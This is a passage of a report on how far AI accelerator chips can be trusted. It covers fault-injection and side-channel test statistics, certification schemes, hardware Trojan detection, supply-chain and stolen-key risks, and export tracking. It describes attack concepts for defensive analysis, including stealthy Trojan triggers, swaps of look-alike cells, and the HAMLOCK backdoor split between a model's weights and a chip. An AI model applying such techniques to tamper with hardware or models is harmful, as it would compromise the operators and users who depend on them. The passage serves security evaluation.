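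T/CSAC 024 calls for the result under the best injection conditions, but does not specify whether attempts made while searching for those conditions count towards the 10,000. A stronger test would search first and then make all 10,000 attempts at the most promising settings. Even then, the 0.03 per cent limit would apply only to the chips and kinds of disturbance the laboratory tested.

### What 100,000 recordings can reveal

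A side-channel test looks for a small signal in noise, so its statistics are different. In one common approach, the tester divides recordings of the chip's power use into two equal groups according to the data the chip was processing, then compares the groups' average power at each moment. If the chip leaks nothing, the averages differ only by chance. With N recordings in total and random noise of standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

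2σ / √N

For 100,000 recordings, this is about 0.6 per cent of the noise. A recording may cover 10,000 moments, and at about 450 of them the averages would differ by more than two standard errors through chance alone. Testers therefore use a stricter threshold, often 4.5 standard errors. To cross that threshold 95 per cent of the time, a real difference has to be about 6.1 standard errors, so the smallest leak that the test can reliably detect is:

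d ≈ 6.1 × 2σ / √N ≈ 12.3σ / √N

| Recordings | Smallest leak found 95% of the time, as a share of the noise | Recording time at 100 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 12% | Under 2 minutes |
| 100,000 | 3.9% | 17 minutes |
| 10 million | 0.39% | 28 hours |
| 1 billion | 0.039% | 116 days |

The smallest leak an attacker can find shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so finding a leak ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many recordings. Fault injection favours the defender less, because a hundred times as many attempts can exploit a weakness a hundred times rarer. Still, the minimum of 100,000 recordings is modest, since an attacker who has the chip for a long weekend could collect over a hundred times as many.

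The formula assumes independent recordings, precise alignment and a leak that changes the average at a single moment. Some chips mix random values into their calculations to hide such a change, but an attacker may still find a pattern by combining measurements from several moments. An attacker with a better probe also records less noise (a smaller σ), which makes the same leak easier to detect. However, a detectable leak is not always enough to recover a key, so a chip that fails this test may still be hard to break. T/CSAC 024 sets the number of recordings but does not specify the analysis or the acceptable noise, so two laboratories could reach different verdicts on the same chip.

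### Four routes to a certificate or review

Test results are more credible if an outside body has checked them. Four existing schemes for such checks can apply to an accelerator or to the security module inside it.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who pays | Time | After a firmware update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | The security claims the maker submits | Usually the maker | Varies with the depth of the evaluation | Small changes need a maintenance review, large ones a new evaluation |
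| FIPS 140-3 | The part that encrypts, signs and holds keys | The maker, with a government fee paid through the laboratory | About 29 months for NVIDIA's H100 | Revalidation, with lighter routes for small changes and security fixes |
| GM/T 0008 | The cryptography in a security chip | The maker | T/CSAC 024 gives no figure | T/CSAC 024 does not require a new certificate |
| OCP S.A.F.E. | Firmware and how the maker produces it | The maker or a partner | About two months for Caliptra | Review of the changes |

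#### Common Criteria and GM/T 0008

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The maker writes a security target, a document that lists the product's security claims and the threats they address. An approved laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national authority issues the certificate. A higher assurance level means that the laboratory examined the product more thoroughly, but not necessarily that the maker claimed stronger security. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models for confidential computing. If a chipmaker makes the same exclusion in a security target, a certificate is not evidence that the chip resists physical attacks, even at a high assurance level.

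The mandatory cryptography clause in T/CSAC 024 relies on China's GM/T 0008. The tester checks this clause only by inspecting the certificate, so the check adds no evidence beyond the earlier cryptographic test.

#### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules. American and Canadian authorities jointly run the program that validates modules against it. Federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data must use validated modules. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to test the module and send a report to NIST. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, the laboratory must pay NIST's fee before the review begins.

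NVIDIA's H100 has a FIPS 140 certificate at Level 2, the second of four levels, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a notice from Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA get it. The process took about 29 months. *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, from the certification data archive sec-certs, shows the H100 in testing from 22 February 2024. The authorities were still resolving comments on 25 July 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026). The certificate was probably issued between 28 July and 5 August, because its number falls between those of two certificates with those dates in *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec.

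By then NVIDIA was already selling Blackwell accelerators, which the H100's certificate does not cover, so the company that rents eight accelerators like those in the B300 can't rely on it. No Blackwell GPU appears in NIST's review queue of 26 November 2026 or in its *IUT List* of modules in laboratory testing on 28 November, but the two lists together hide nine entries, which could include one. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that a security module for NVIDIA's Vera host processor was in review until at least 6 November. The module was not among the entries displayed on 26 November, so NIST may have validated it, or its entry may be hidden. AMD has had Versal, a programmable chip that can run AI models, in testing since August 2025.

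Much of the delay can come from waiting for review to start. A security module for Amazon's Nitro cards spent at least 377 days in NIST's queue, including 329 waiting for review, and an Intel module spent at least 341 days there, including 250 waiting for review, according to sec-certs. The queue seems to be getting shorter. It fell from 245 modules in late July to 181 in late November, and the Vera module waited only 22 days for its review to start.

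The certificate also covers only cryptographic modules. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) states that the authorities validate these modules' testing results. For an accelerator, this is useful evidence that encryption works correctly and that the module handles keys properly, but not that the GPU's firewall keeps the hypervisor out of memory or that the chip multiplies numbers correctly. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* explains that the standard introduced tests for side-channel protection at its higher levels, so a buyer should not assume that a Level 2 module has passed them.

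#### The Open Compute Project's firmware reviews

The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. scheme covers the firmware of data-centre devices, including GPUs and other accelerators (Open Compute Project, *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*). An approved security company identifies the likely threats to a device, then reviews its firmware and publishes a short report. IOActive (2026), one of these companies, gives the full report only to the client and a digitally signed short version to cloud providers. Although the scheme focuses on firmware, IOActive recommends that reviews of a root of trust also cover the circuit design and include side-channel and fault injection tests.

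NCC Group assessed Caliptra for Microsoft under this scheme in August and September 2023. The company, which had also helped design the scheme, says its short report covered Caliptra's permanent start-up code and two later stages of firmware. The review was far quicker than the H100's validation, but it covered only one component, and no government body had to approve the result.

NCC Group explains that a S.A.F.E. review has no pass or fail result. A report shows only that a reviewer examined the firmware with a common method, so it can include serious unresolved problems. Yet the Open Compute Project lists reviewed devices as "approved" products and gives their makers a logo to use. A buyer who sees the logo but does not read the report could easily mistake the review for a favourable verdict. A newer set of requirements, S.O.L.I.D., could reduce this confusion. Semiconductor Engineering's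 *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* describes how a reviewer can check a device against these requirements, so that the report also confirms compliance.

### When the firmware changes

If NVIDIA fixes a serious flaw in the H100's firmware after certification, and the fix changes the certified module, customers must choose between the certified version with its known flaw and an updated version that the certificate does not yet cover. Most customers should install the update, but the choice is harder for an agency that must use certified cryptography.

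NIST has tried to make such updates easier to certify. atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020) describes how, under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, a maker could get a fix for a vulnerability on the official CVE list certified without paying NIST's fee. The laboratory repeated the relevant tests, and the certificate kept its original expiry date. If more than 30 per cent of the module's security-relevant features changed, the maker needed a new validation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) also has separate routes for vulnerability fixes, other updates and changes that do not affect security. The 2025 version of the manual adds an interim form of validation and minimum tests for changes that do not affect security.

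Long evaluations make the problem worse because makers keep updating their firmware in the meantime. NVIDIA (2025) released a new version of its confidential computing software in August 2025, about a year before the H100 received its certificate. If a maker froze its firmware for 29 months to keep the tested version current, the chip could fail the Chinese rule against serious vulnerabilities that have been public for more than six months.

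Rollback protection can also prevent a return to the certified version. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that users of H100-generation accelerators cannot go back from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If a certificate covered only the earlier firmware, a customer who had updated would have no supported way to go back. Corsec's notice gives no firmware version for the H100's certificate but refers readers to NIST's website for the module's security policy. Customers can compare the certified version with the one in the accelerator's attestation report.

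### Why certificates are still worth having

Reviewers can often examine designs and source code that customers never see, which matters most for closed firmware such as NVIDIA's. A reviewer who reads the start-up code may notice that skipping a single instruction would defeat the signature check, a weakness that testers could miss with 10,000 badly timed fault injections. FIPS 140-3 also requires makers to document their source of random numbers. If those numbers were predictable, attackers could guess a chip's keys, and customers would be unlikely to notice.

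Even a limited attack trial can expose a badly protected chip. A chip on which 0.1 per cent of injections succeed would almost never pass a test of 10,000 attempts, so the test would keep the weakest designs off the market if buyers insisted on it. Semiconductor Engineering's article recommends a review before the firmware is finished, when makers can still fix the problems reviewers find.

Microsoft argues in its case for S.A.F.E. that publishing short reports of review results gives everyone access to security evidence about hardware. Without such reports, cloud customers would each have to pay for similar tests, and most would probably do none.

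The maker usually chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. FIPS 140-3 limits this risk because NIST reviews the laboratory's report and can send it back with questions. Under S.A.F.E., the main safeguard is that the reviewer signs the short report, which puts its reputation at stake. T/CSAC 024 has neither safeguard for most of its tests, so a buyer who receives a T/CSAC 024 test report should ask who did the testing.

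## Hidden functions and changes made during manufacture

None of the 19 requirements in T/CSAC 024 covers undocumented chip functions. A laboratory can confirm that a chip refuses altered firmware without learning what most of its circuits do. Attestation does not reveal undocumented functions in the circuits either, because it covers only firmware. A buyer needs other methods to find out whether somebody added a function to an accelerator or swapped the chip for another.

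### What people mean by a backdoor

People use the word "backdoor" for several things that differ in who created them and why.

| Term | What it is | Who created it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware Trojan | A hidden malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture | An attacker | Replace the chip |
| Undocumented debug function | A feature for testing or repair that the maker did not tell customers about | The maker, usually for its own engineers | Switch it off or block access to it |
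| Remote disabling function | A feature that lets somebody stop or limit the chip from a distance | The maker, openly or secretly, or an attacker | Block the command, if the customer knows how it arrives |
| Ordinary vulnerability | A mistake that an attacker can exploit | Nobody, on purpose | Update the firmware, or replace the chip if the mistake is in the circuits |

Examining a circuit often does not reveal its purpose. In 2023, the security company Kaspersky reported that attackers had taken over iPhones partly by using undocumented hardware registers. Kaspersky guessed that Apple used the registers for debugging or testing, or had included them by mistake, but an attacker who wanted deniable access could have designed the same thing.

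An unintentional flaw can also be as hard to remove as a Trojan. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* mentions Starbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2020 that broke an encryption feature in a family of programmable chips. Researchers said only replacing the chip would fix it.

A remote disabling function works only if the command can reach it, so a customer can sometimes block it by isolating the server. But isolation would disable a chip that must regularly receive a new licence to keep working.

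### Who could change a chip, and when

An accelerator begins as code, some of which engineers write themselves and some of which they license from outside suppliers. Design software turns the code into a layout, a map of the chip's transistors and wires, and a factory called a foundry makes the chip from that layout. Other companies may then package the chip, mount it on a board and ship the server.

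| Stage | Who could make a change | Evidence that might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | The supplier or one of its employees | Suspicious code in the block |
| Design and design software | The chip company's engineers, the software's supplier, or an intruder | Differences between saved versions of the design; access logs |
| Fabrication | Foundry staff, or somebody who alters the layout file on its way there | Circuits that differ from the designer's copy of the layout |
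| Packaging | The packaging company, which could swap or add a chip | Unexpected shapes in an X-ray image |
| Board assembly and loading of firmware and keys | The board maker or its staff | Extra components; firmware measurements that do not match; no trace on the chip if somebody copied a key |
| Shipping, repair and resale | Carriers, distributors and repair shops | Broken seals; gaps in the records; a missing or wrong device certificate |

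In the NIST white paper *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) say that a Trojan in the chip itself has to be inserted before packaging. They rate the threat at 10 if everyone who could insert one works together, 8 if everyone but the manufacturer does, and 6 if everyone but the designer does. These numbers give only a ranking. Leaving out the designer lowers the rating more because a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a trigger that testers will almost never activate, while a manufacturer has to add circuits to a finished layout, where they are easier to notice.

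The stage at which a Trojan is inserted also determines which checks can detect it. If a licensed block contains a Trojan, the layout and the finished chip will both contain it, so comparing them will reveal no difference. Only examining the block's code could find it.

### Checking the design

Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* (2026) describes VeriChat, an AI assistant from the University of Florida that runs verification tools on design files. Its developers hid a Trojan in a small part of an encryption circuit. When three particular bytes occur in a row, the Trojan leaks the secret key one bit at a time through a status light.

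VeriChat counted the circuit's memory elements and found several that the circuit did not need. A simulation then showed the key leaking, and a formal check proved mathematically that the design could leak data. The simulation is the least convincing evidence because it used the exact trigger, which an engineer facing a real Trojan would not know. The developers also knew which Trojan the circuit contained, because they had planted it.

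*TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a language model to convert design code into numbers, which other programs use to identify suspicious modules and lines. Its dataset has more than 17,000 designs with four families of Trojan. The method might be worse at detecting Trojans from other families.

These tools are most useful to chip companies, which can check the blocks they license. A company that rents NVIDIA accelerators cannot use the tools because it does not have NVIDIA's design files.

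### Testing how the chip behaves

A tester without the design can feed the chip inputs and check the outputs. If a Trojan waits for one particular pattern of k bits, a random input has a 1 in 2^k chance of activating it. At a billion random inputs a second, the average wait would be:

| Length of trigger | Average time to hit it |
|---|---|
| 24 bits | 0.017 seconds |
| 48 bits | 3.3 days |
| 64 bits | 585 years |
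| 128 bits | About 10^22 years |

The Trojan in the VeriChat demonstration has a 24-bit trigger. Help Net Security says the odds of setting it off, about six in a hundred million per cycle, are low enough for it to slip through routine testing. That is plausible for a slow simulation, but a finished chip running random data at full speed would set it off many times a second. A tester who checked only the encrypted output could still miss it, because the key leaks through the light. An attacker can lengthen the trigger with very little extra circuitry, and each added bit doubles the number of values to search.

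Many chips test themselves and compress the results into a short signature. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that an attacker can design a Trojan so that the altered circuit produces the same signature as an unaltered one.

Attackers can also use an AI model to hide a trigger. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack that researchers split between a model and a chip. They changed the weights of at most three neurons so that these neurons produce unusually high values when an image contains a chosen mark, such as a small coloured square. One circuit in the chip detects the high values, and another then forces the wrong answer.

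In the simplest version, the altered chip misclassified every marked image. Without it, the same model misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of them, and two tools for finding tampered models detected nothing. With the chip, accuracy on normal images fell by a few per cent at most, so ordinary tests of the model and chip together would probably not raise suspicion either.

HAMLOCK targets chips in devices such as phones and cars, and the attacker has to alter both the chip and the model's weights. A company that trains its own model and checks the hash of its weights before loading them is therefore better protected than one that downloads a model from an unknown source.

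### Comparing the chip with its layout

A dormant Trojan still takes up space on the chip, so an inspector may be able to see it without knowing what triggers it. The most thorough method is to grind or etch the chip down, which destroys it, and photograph it with an electron microscope.

In the best-known public test of this method, in 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues tested chips made with 28, 40, 65 and 90 nanometre processes, where a smaller number generally means smaller and newer circuits. They could not alter the finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and looked for differences between the chips and the altered files. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they found 37 of the changes, and the three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. The method also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million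 standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that designers combine to build a chip.

The researchers hoped that cleaner images would solve the problem at 28 nm. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and concluded that cleaner images would not be enough. Their improved method caught every change in the original test, but an attacker could have chosen changes that are harder to detect. In the 28 nm cell library, they found five pairs of cells that do different things but have identical patterns of vertical contacts, the feature their method compares. Some pairs consist of a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

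The researchers altered the design of a small processor to show what an attacker could do with such pairs. Swapping two cells at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but they had images of nearly all the cells involved. The result weakens the NIST paper's argument that manufacturers have to add visible circuits, because swapping cells adds none. However, the Trojan is always active, so a tester who tried a forbidden operation would notice it. A version with a trigger would need many more swaps.

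The remedy adds little to a chip's area or power use if the designer applies it before manufacture. Without the nine cell types in the five pairs, the 28 nm design took up 0.013 per cent more area and used 0.022 per cent more power. An attacker could still insert one of these cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI accelerators such as NVIDIA's H100, which uses a process several generations newer than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, but they base this prediction on a single 28 nm library.

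AI can speed up the comparison. In *DEEP-LENS*, Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026) trained a model to reconstruct a chip's layout from noisy microscope images. The model detected layout changes with over 91 per cent accuracy, but the images covered less than 0.2 per cent of one small chip. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) explains that preparing and photographing even one chip takes so much work that a single organisation struggles to collect enough training data. It examines whether several organisations could train a shared model without exchanging their images.

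Chip size is another obstacle. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) puts the time to photograph a chip 1.5 mm square in high detail at about 31 days. At that rate, one microscope would need about 30 years for a large AI chip of 800 square millimetres. Newer microscopes may be much faster, but a larger chip would also produce more false alarms. At the 2023 rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce over 300,000.

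### Measuring and X-raying the chip without destroying it

Extra circuits use power and can slow signals down, so a tester can look for chips whose power use or timing differs from that of known good ones. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose checking power use as a middle step between basic tests and forensic work that takes days to weeks per device. They record the power use of a simple processor during a standard task and train an AI model on good devices only, so it needs no examples of attacks. The model flags devices whose power use differs from that of the good ones.

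Small Trojans can't be distinguished from the normal variation between chips. *Two Countermeasures* puts the usual detection limit at Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, a tester could therefore miss several million added transistors. Dorschel and colleagues needed to swap only two cells. The method also depends on clean reference chips. If the foundry put the same Trojan in every chip, the model would learn the Trojan's power use as normal.

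X-rays can show the inside of a chip, but not yet at the required speed and detail. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, enough to see the finest wiring in a modern chip. The researchers used a particle accelerator to image a sample less than five thousandths of a millimetre wide, cut from the chip. Another of the institute's methods can image flat samples without cutting out a piece, but at a coarser resolution of about 19 nanometres.

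Ordinary laboratories are much further behind. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector*, Fonseca, Levine and colleagues (2026) cut their group's imaging time for part of an old 130 nm chip from about 240 hours to just over ten. The part was only about 1,200 cubic micrometres, and they had to thin the chip first. Covering 800 square millimetres to the same depth would take one instrument about 2,500 years, or 500 years at the faster rate they consider possible. They conclude that the industry has no great option for rapid, non-destructive imaging in its own laboratories at resolutions finer than 500 nanometres.

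Lower-resolution X-rays can reveal an extra chip in a package. But *Design Guidelines for In-line X-ray Inspection in Advanced Packaging Technology* (2026) reports that production-line X-rays cannot adequately resolve some of the fine wiring in CoWoS, a type of packaging NVIDIA uses for its data-centre GPUs.

### Counterfeits and provenance records

Counterfeiters usually want money rather than access to the systems that use their chips. They may sell a used chip as new or print a better model's number on a cheaper one. In 2010, US prosecutors charged two people at VisionTech, a Florida company, over sales of counterfeit chips to customers including the US Navy. One of the two pleaded guilty.

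Circuits slow down with age, so electrical measurements can reveal some counterfeits, although Thummala and colleagues warn that a worn counterfeit and a genuine older part can look alike. An accelerator with a certified key is harder to imitate, but the certificate does not show whether a genuine chip has already been used for years in another owner's data centre.

A provenance record could show who made, tested, held and repaired each chip. Such records are still at an early stage. In 2024, NIST collected views on chip security from industry, researchers and government (NIST, *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain*, 2025). *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST* (Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi, 2026) lists two further workshops and a "Phase 0" traceability effort by the industry association SEMI.

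A supply-chain record can reveal a missing week in transit or the same serial number in two places, but not a Trojan that a foundry employee inserted during an authorised production step, because the entry for that step would look normal. The record also tracks the chip's label rather than the chip itself, unless each holder makes the chip sign a challenge on arrival.

Makers can also protect chips against tampering after manufacture. TechRadar reports that AMD plans chips with a second layer of circuitry bonded to the back. The layer would detect physical attacks, and the chip would not start if somebody removed the layer. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. The layer would not reveal anything added before AMD attached it.

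### When an inspection finds nothing

A clean inspection is evidence against a Trojan only to the extent that the inspection would have found one. Let p be the chance, before the inspection, that the chip contains a Trojan, and d the chance that the inspection would detect it. If the inspection finds nothing, and false alarms are negligible, the remaining chance is:

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If the chance p that a chip contains such a Trojan is 1 per cent, an inspection that catches 90 per cent of them and finds nothing lowers that chance to about 0.1 per cent. But a year of random tests at a billion a second has only a 0.2 per cent chance of hitting a 64-bit trigger, so a year of tests that finds nothing lowers the chance of a Trojan only to 0.998 per cent.

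A dormant Trojan is still visible under a microscope, so imaging can have a much higher d. Imaging loses this advantage if the attacker swaps cells that look the same, or if the Trojan was already in the design. Detection also depends on how many chips the attacker changed. A change to the foundry's masks, the stencils for the circuits, affects every chip made with them, so the buyer can learn about the others by destroying one for inspection. But if somebody swapped ten chips in a delivery of 10,000, a buyer who destroyed 20 at random would have only a 2 per cent chance of including a swapped one.

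### Cheaper routes and known cases

Researchers designed all the Trojans in the studies above. There is less public evidence of real attacks on hardware, and most of it concerns later stages. Internal US National Security Agency (NSA) documents, which journalists published in 2014, describe staff intercepting shipments of network equipment, adding implants and sending the equipment on. The VisionTech fraud and the attacks through Apple's undocumented registers are also well documented, though neither involved a Trojan.

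Other cases remain disputed. In 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied the report, and no one has publicly shown one of the chips. In 2025, Chinese authorities raised suspicions of hidden functions in NVIDIA's H20 accelerator, and NVIDIA denied there were any.

No Trojan has been confirmed in an AI accelerator, but this is weak evidence that none exists, since few people could have found one. A better reason to think such attacks are rare is that attackers have easier options. NSA released guidance on threats to custom chips on 25 August 2026. According to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026), the guidance sorts possible compromises into 18 categories, and related reports will assess the access, technology and resources each requires. They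 will also consider how reliably an attacker could direct the attack at a particular target and time.

By these measures, firmware is usually the better route for an attacker. Someone who controls a management controller or a repair shop can alter one chosen server within a week and restore it afterwards. Thummala and colleagues note that legitimate reprogramming during repair can hide such a change. A foundry Trojan takes months to reach customers, goes into every chip made from the altered masks, and remains as evidence. Dorschel and colleagues point out that a single person with access to the layout files could swap cells, so inserting a Trojan may not take a large conspiracy. Making it useful, dormant and hard to find takes far more skill than inserting it.

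A Trojan could be worth the effort for an intelligence agency. Secure boot and attestation can expose altered firmware, and an update can remove it, but these measures can't expose or remove a change in the circuits. The company with the trillion-weight model will still reduce its risk more by spending money on checking firmware and controlling repairs than on inspecting chips under microscopes. A government buying thousands of accelerators for military use has more reason to pay for both, and can spare a few chips for inspection that destroys them.

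## Why trust in chips matters across the AI supply chain

A hospital that uses an AI service depends on accelerators it has never bought or tested. A model developer, a cloud operator and a server builder stand between the hospital and the chipmaker, and each relies on companies further up the supply chain. Trust in chips also matters to governments. The United States wants to know where exported accelerators end up, while China wants to be sure nobody abroad can track or disable the ones it imports, so a feature such as location tracking can reassure one government and alarm the other.

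### How each layer depends on those below it

| Layer | What it relies on | What it can check itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Licensed designs, design software and the foundry | Its own design files and a sample of finished chips |
| Server builder | Genuine chips with sound firmware | Device certificates, signatures and stress tests |
| Cloud operator | Unaltered servers and safe updates | Firmware measurements and test calculations |
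| Model developer | The hardware, and the operator's honesty and physical security | Signed reports, if the hardware produces them |
| User | All of these companies | Usually only the answers |

An AI company's customers can check the least of anyone in the supply chain. Ruiloba Portilla points out that they have no reliable way to detect whether the company has replaced a model with a cheaper one or changed its standing instructions. They also have no proof that the model they use is the one that went through safety evaluations. An accelerator could help by signing a record of the model it loaded, but that record can't be trusted if somebody has stolen the chip's key.

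Chips often pass through more companies between maker and operator than the table shows. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy NVIDIA's chips from NVIDIA itself, some from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, and some from small resellers around the world, which a few large distributors supply. Each extra company is another place where somebody could alter a server or the maker could lose track of it.

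### What one stolen signing key could do

Suppose a thief copies the private key an accelerator maker uses to sign its firmware. The thief writes firmware that leaks data from accelerator memory, gives it a high version number and signs it. Every chip that accepts the maker's key will run this firmware. Rollback protection does not help, because the version looks new.

The thief still has to deliver the file, for example through a hacked update server or a management controller. If a server builder receives it, the file passes the signature check, and the builder may install it on every machine it ships. The file also passes the cloud operator's secure boot. A model developer that rents the machines can lose its weights, and the hospital's questions become readable, even though neither has done anything wrong.

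Attestation can still expose the change, because the altered firmware doesn't match any reference value. This helps only customers who check, and only if the maker's other keys are safe.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | What could still reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Make genuine chips run altered firmware | A mismatch with the reference values |
| Reference value signing key | Make altered firmware look approved, if the thief can also deliver a false reference file | Comparison with other customers' copies of the file |
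| Key that certifies devices | Make a software imitation pass as a genuine chip | A list of public keys that the buyer recorded on delivery |

Recovery can be slow. If the chips can revoke a signing key, as chips with Caliptra can, the maker can switch to a new one. But the revocation has to reach every chip, and an intruder who controls a server can block it. If the maker fixed a single public key in read-only memory, the only complete remedy is to replace the chips. Caliptra's second signature, from the chip's owner, would stop the altered firmware unless the owner mistook it for a routine update and approved it.

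Such a failure is worse when there are few suppliers. Suppose each maker has a 1 per cent chance a year of losing a signing key. If one maker supplies everyone, there is a 1 per cent chance a year that every accelerator is exposed. With five independent makers of equal size, the chance that at least one loses its key rises to about 5 per cent, but each loss exposes only a fifth of the accelerators. The average damage is the same, but the chance that every accelerator is exposed in the same year falls to one in ten billion, and customers of an affected maker can switch to another.

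*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA as the world's leading AI chipmaker. A thief has reason to put far more effort into stealing a single key that opens most of the world's accelerators than one that opens only a few. Chipmakers are also less independent than their brands suggest. Several use the same foundries, and a flaw in a shared design such as Caliptra would affect every company that uses that design in its chips.

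### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over the H20, an accelerator the company sold in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator told NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting material. The regulator cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025).

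According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator's grounds were that US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that US AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors through which anyone could access or control them remotely. In a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it also argued that chips should never have such functions.

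Neither side's statement settles the matter. A proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 has it. The experts' remark has some basis, because Avellar and Grunewald report that a simple location check has worked on the H100. But that check uses the ordinary identity key that attestation needs, and requires no hidden function. Outsiders cannot confirm NVIDIA's denial, because the chip's firmware is closed and a laboratory examining its billions of transistors could miss a well-hidden circuit.

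The dispute was therefore about whom to believe, and the US proposals had given China a reason for doubt before any became law. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said the authorities could extend similar probes to other American chips.

### China's list of evaluated AI chips

A government that cannot verify a foreign chip can favour domestic ones. On 26 May 2026, two Chinese state bodies, one for information security and the other for protecting secrets, added "AI training and inference chips" to their security and reliability evaluation. They published the evaluation's first results in December 2023, for processors, operating systems and databases.

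Li's *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba* (2026) reported that nine chips from seven companies passed, including two of Huawei's Ascend chips and two from Alibaba's T-Head. Digitimes' *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) adds that all nine are Chinese designs and received Level I, that no chip has yet received a higher-level approval, and that the results are valid for three years.

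It is less clear what the evaluation examines. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* reports that chips must pass tests under requirements called Anke V3.0, from the Chinese for "secure and reliable", but does not describe the tests. Digitimes links the list to a wider effort to set standards for supply-chain autonomy, security mechanisms and controllability. If the tests follow those aims, passing depends partly on who controls a chip's design and supply. A foreign chip with strong protections could then do worse than a domestic one with weaker ones.

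The list matters most for sales to government agencies and state-owned companies, which are replacing foreign technology under the Xinchuang policy. Makers choose whether to submit a chip, so a chip's absence from the list is not evidence that it failed. Cambricon is not on the list, but Tom's Hardware reported that the authorities had put it on a separate Xinchuang procurement list in December 2025.

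T/CSAC 024, the Chinese chip specification, took effect two days after the list appeared. Of the five chip designers that helped draft the specification, Huawei, T-Head and Iluvatar CoreX have chips on the list, while Cambricon and Enflame do not. But the reports on the evaluation name only Anke V3.0, so being on the list does not establish that a chip conforms to T/CSAC 024 or has the root key and identity certificate the specification recommends.

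Buying domestic chips removes the threat from a foreign maker, or a government that can give it orders, but doesn't prevent calculation errors, careless operation or theft by someone who physically probes the chip.

### Finding out where exported chips are

The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. After a resale, NVIDIA and the server builders are liable only if they knew the buyer intended to divert the chips, although US guidance forbids deliberately ignoring warning signs.

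Inspections can also fail. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle servers to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working replicas with the makers' labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A cryptographic check of the chips' identity keys would have exposed the replicas.

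#### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to verify the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they learned of a likely diversion. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, and that supporters on the House committee on China argued it would stop Chinese companies from building AI on smuggled American chips.

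The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

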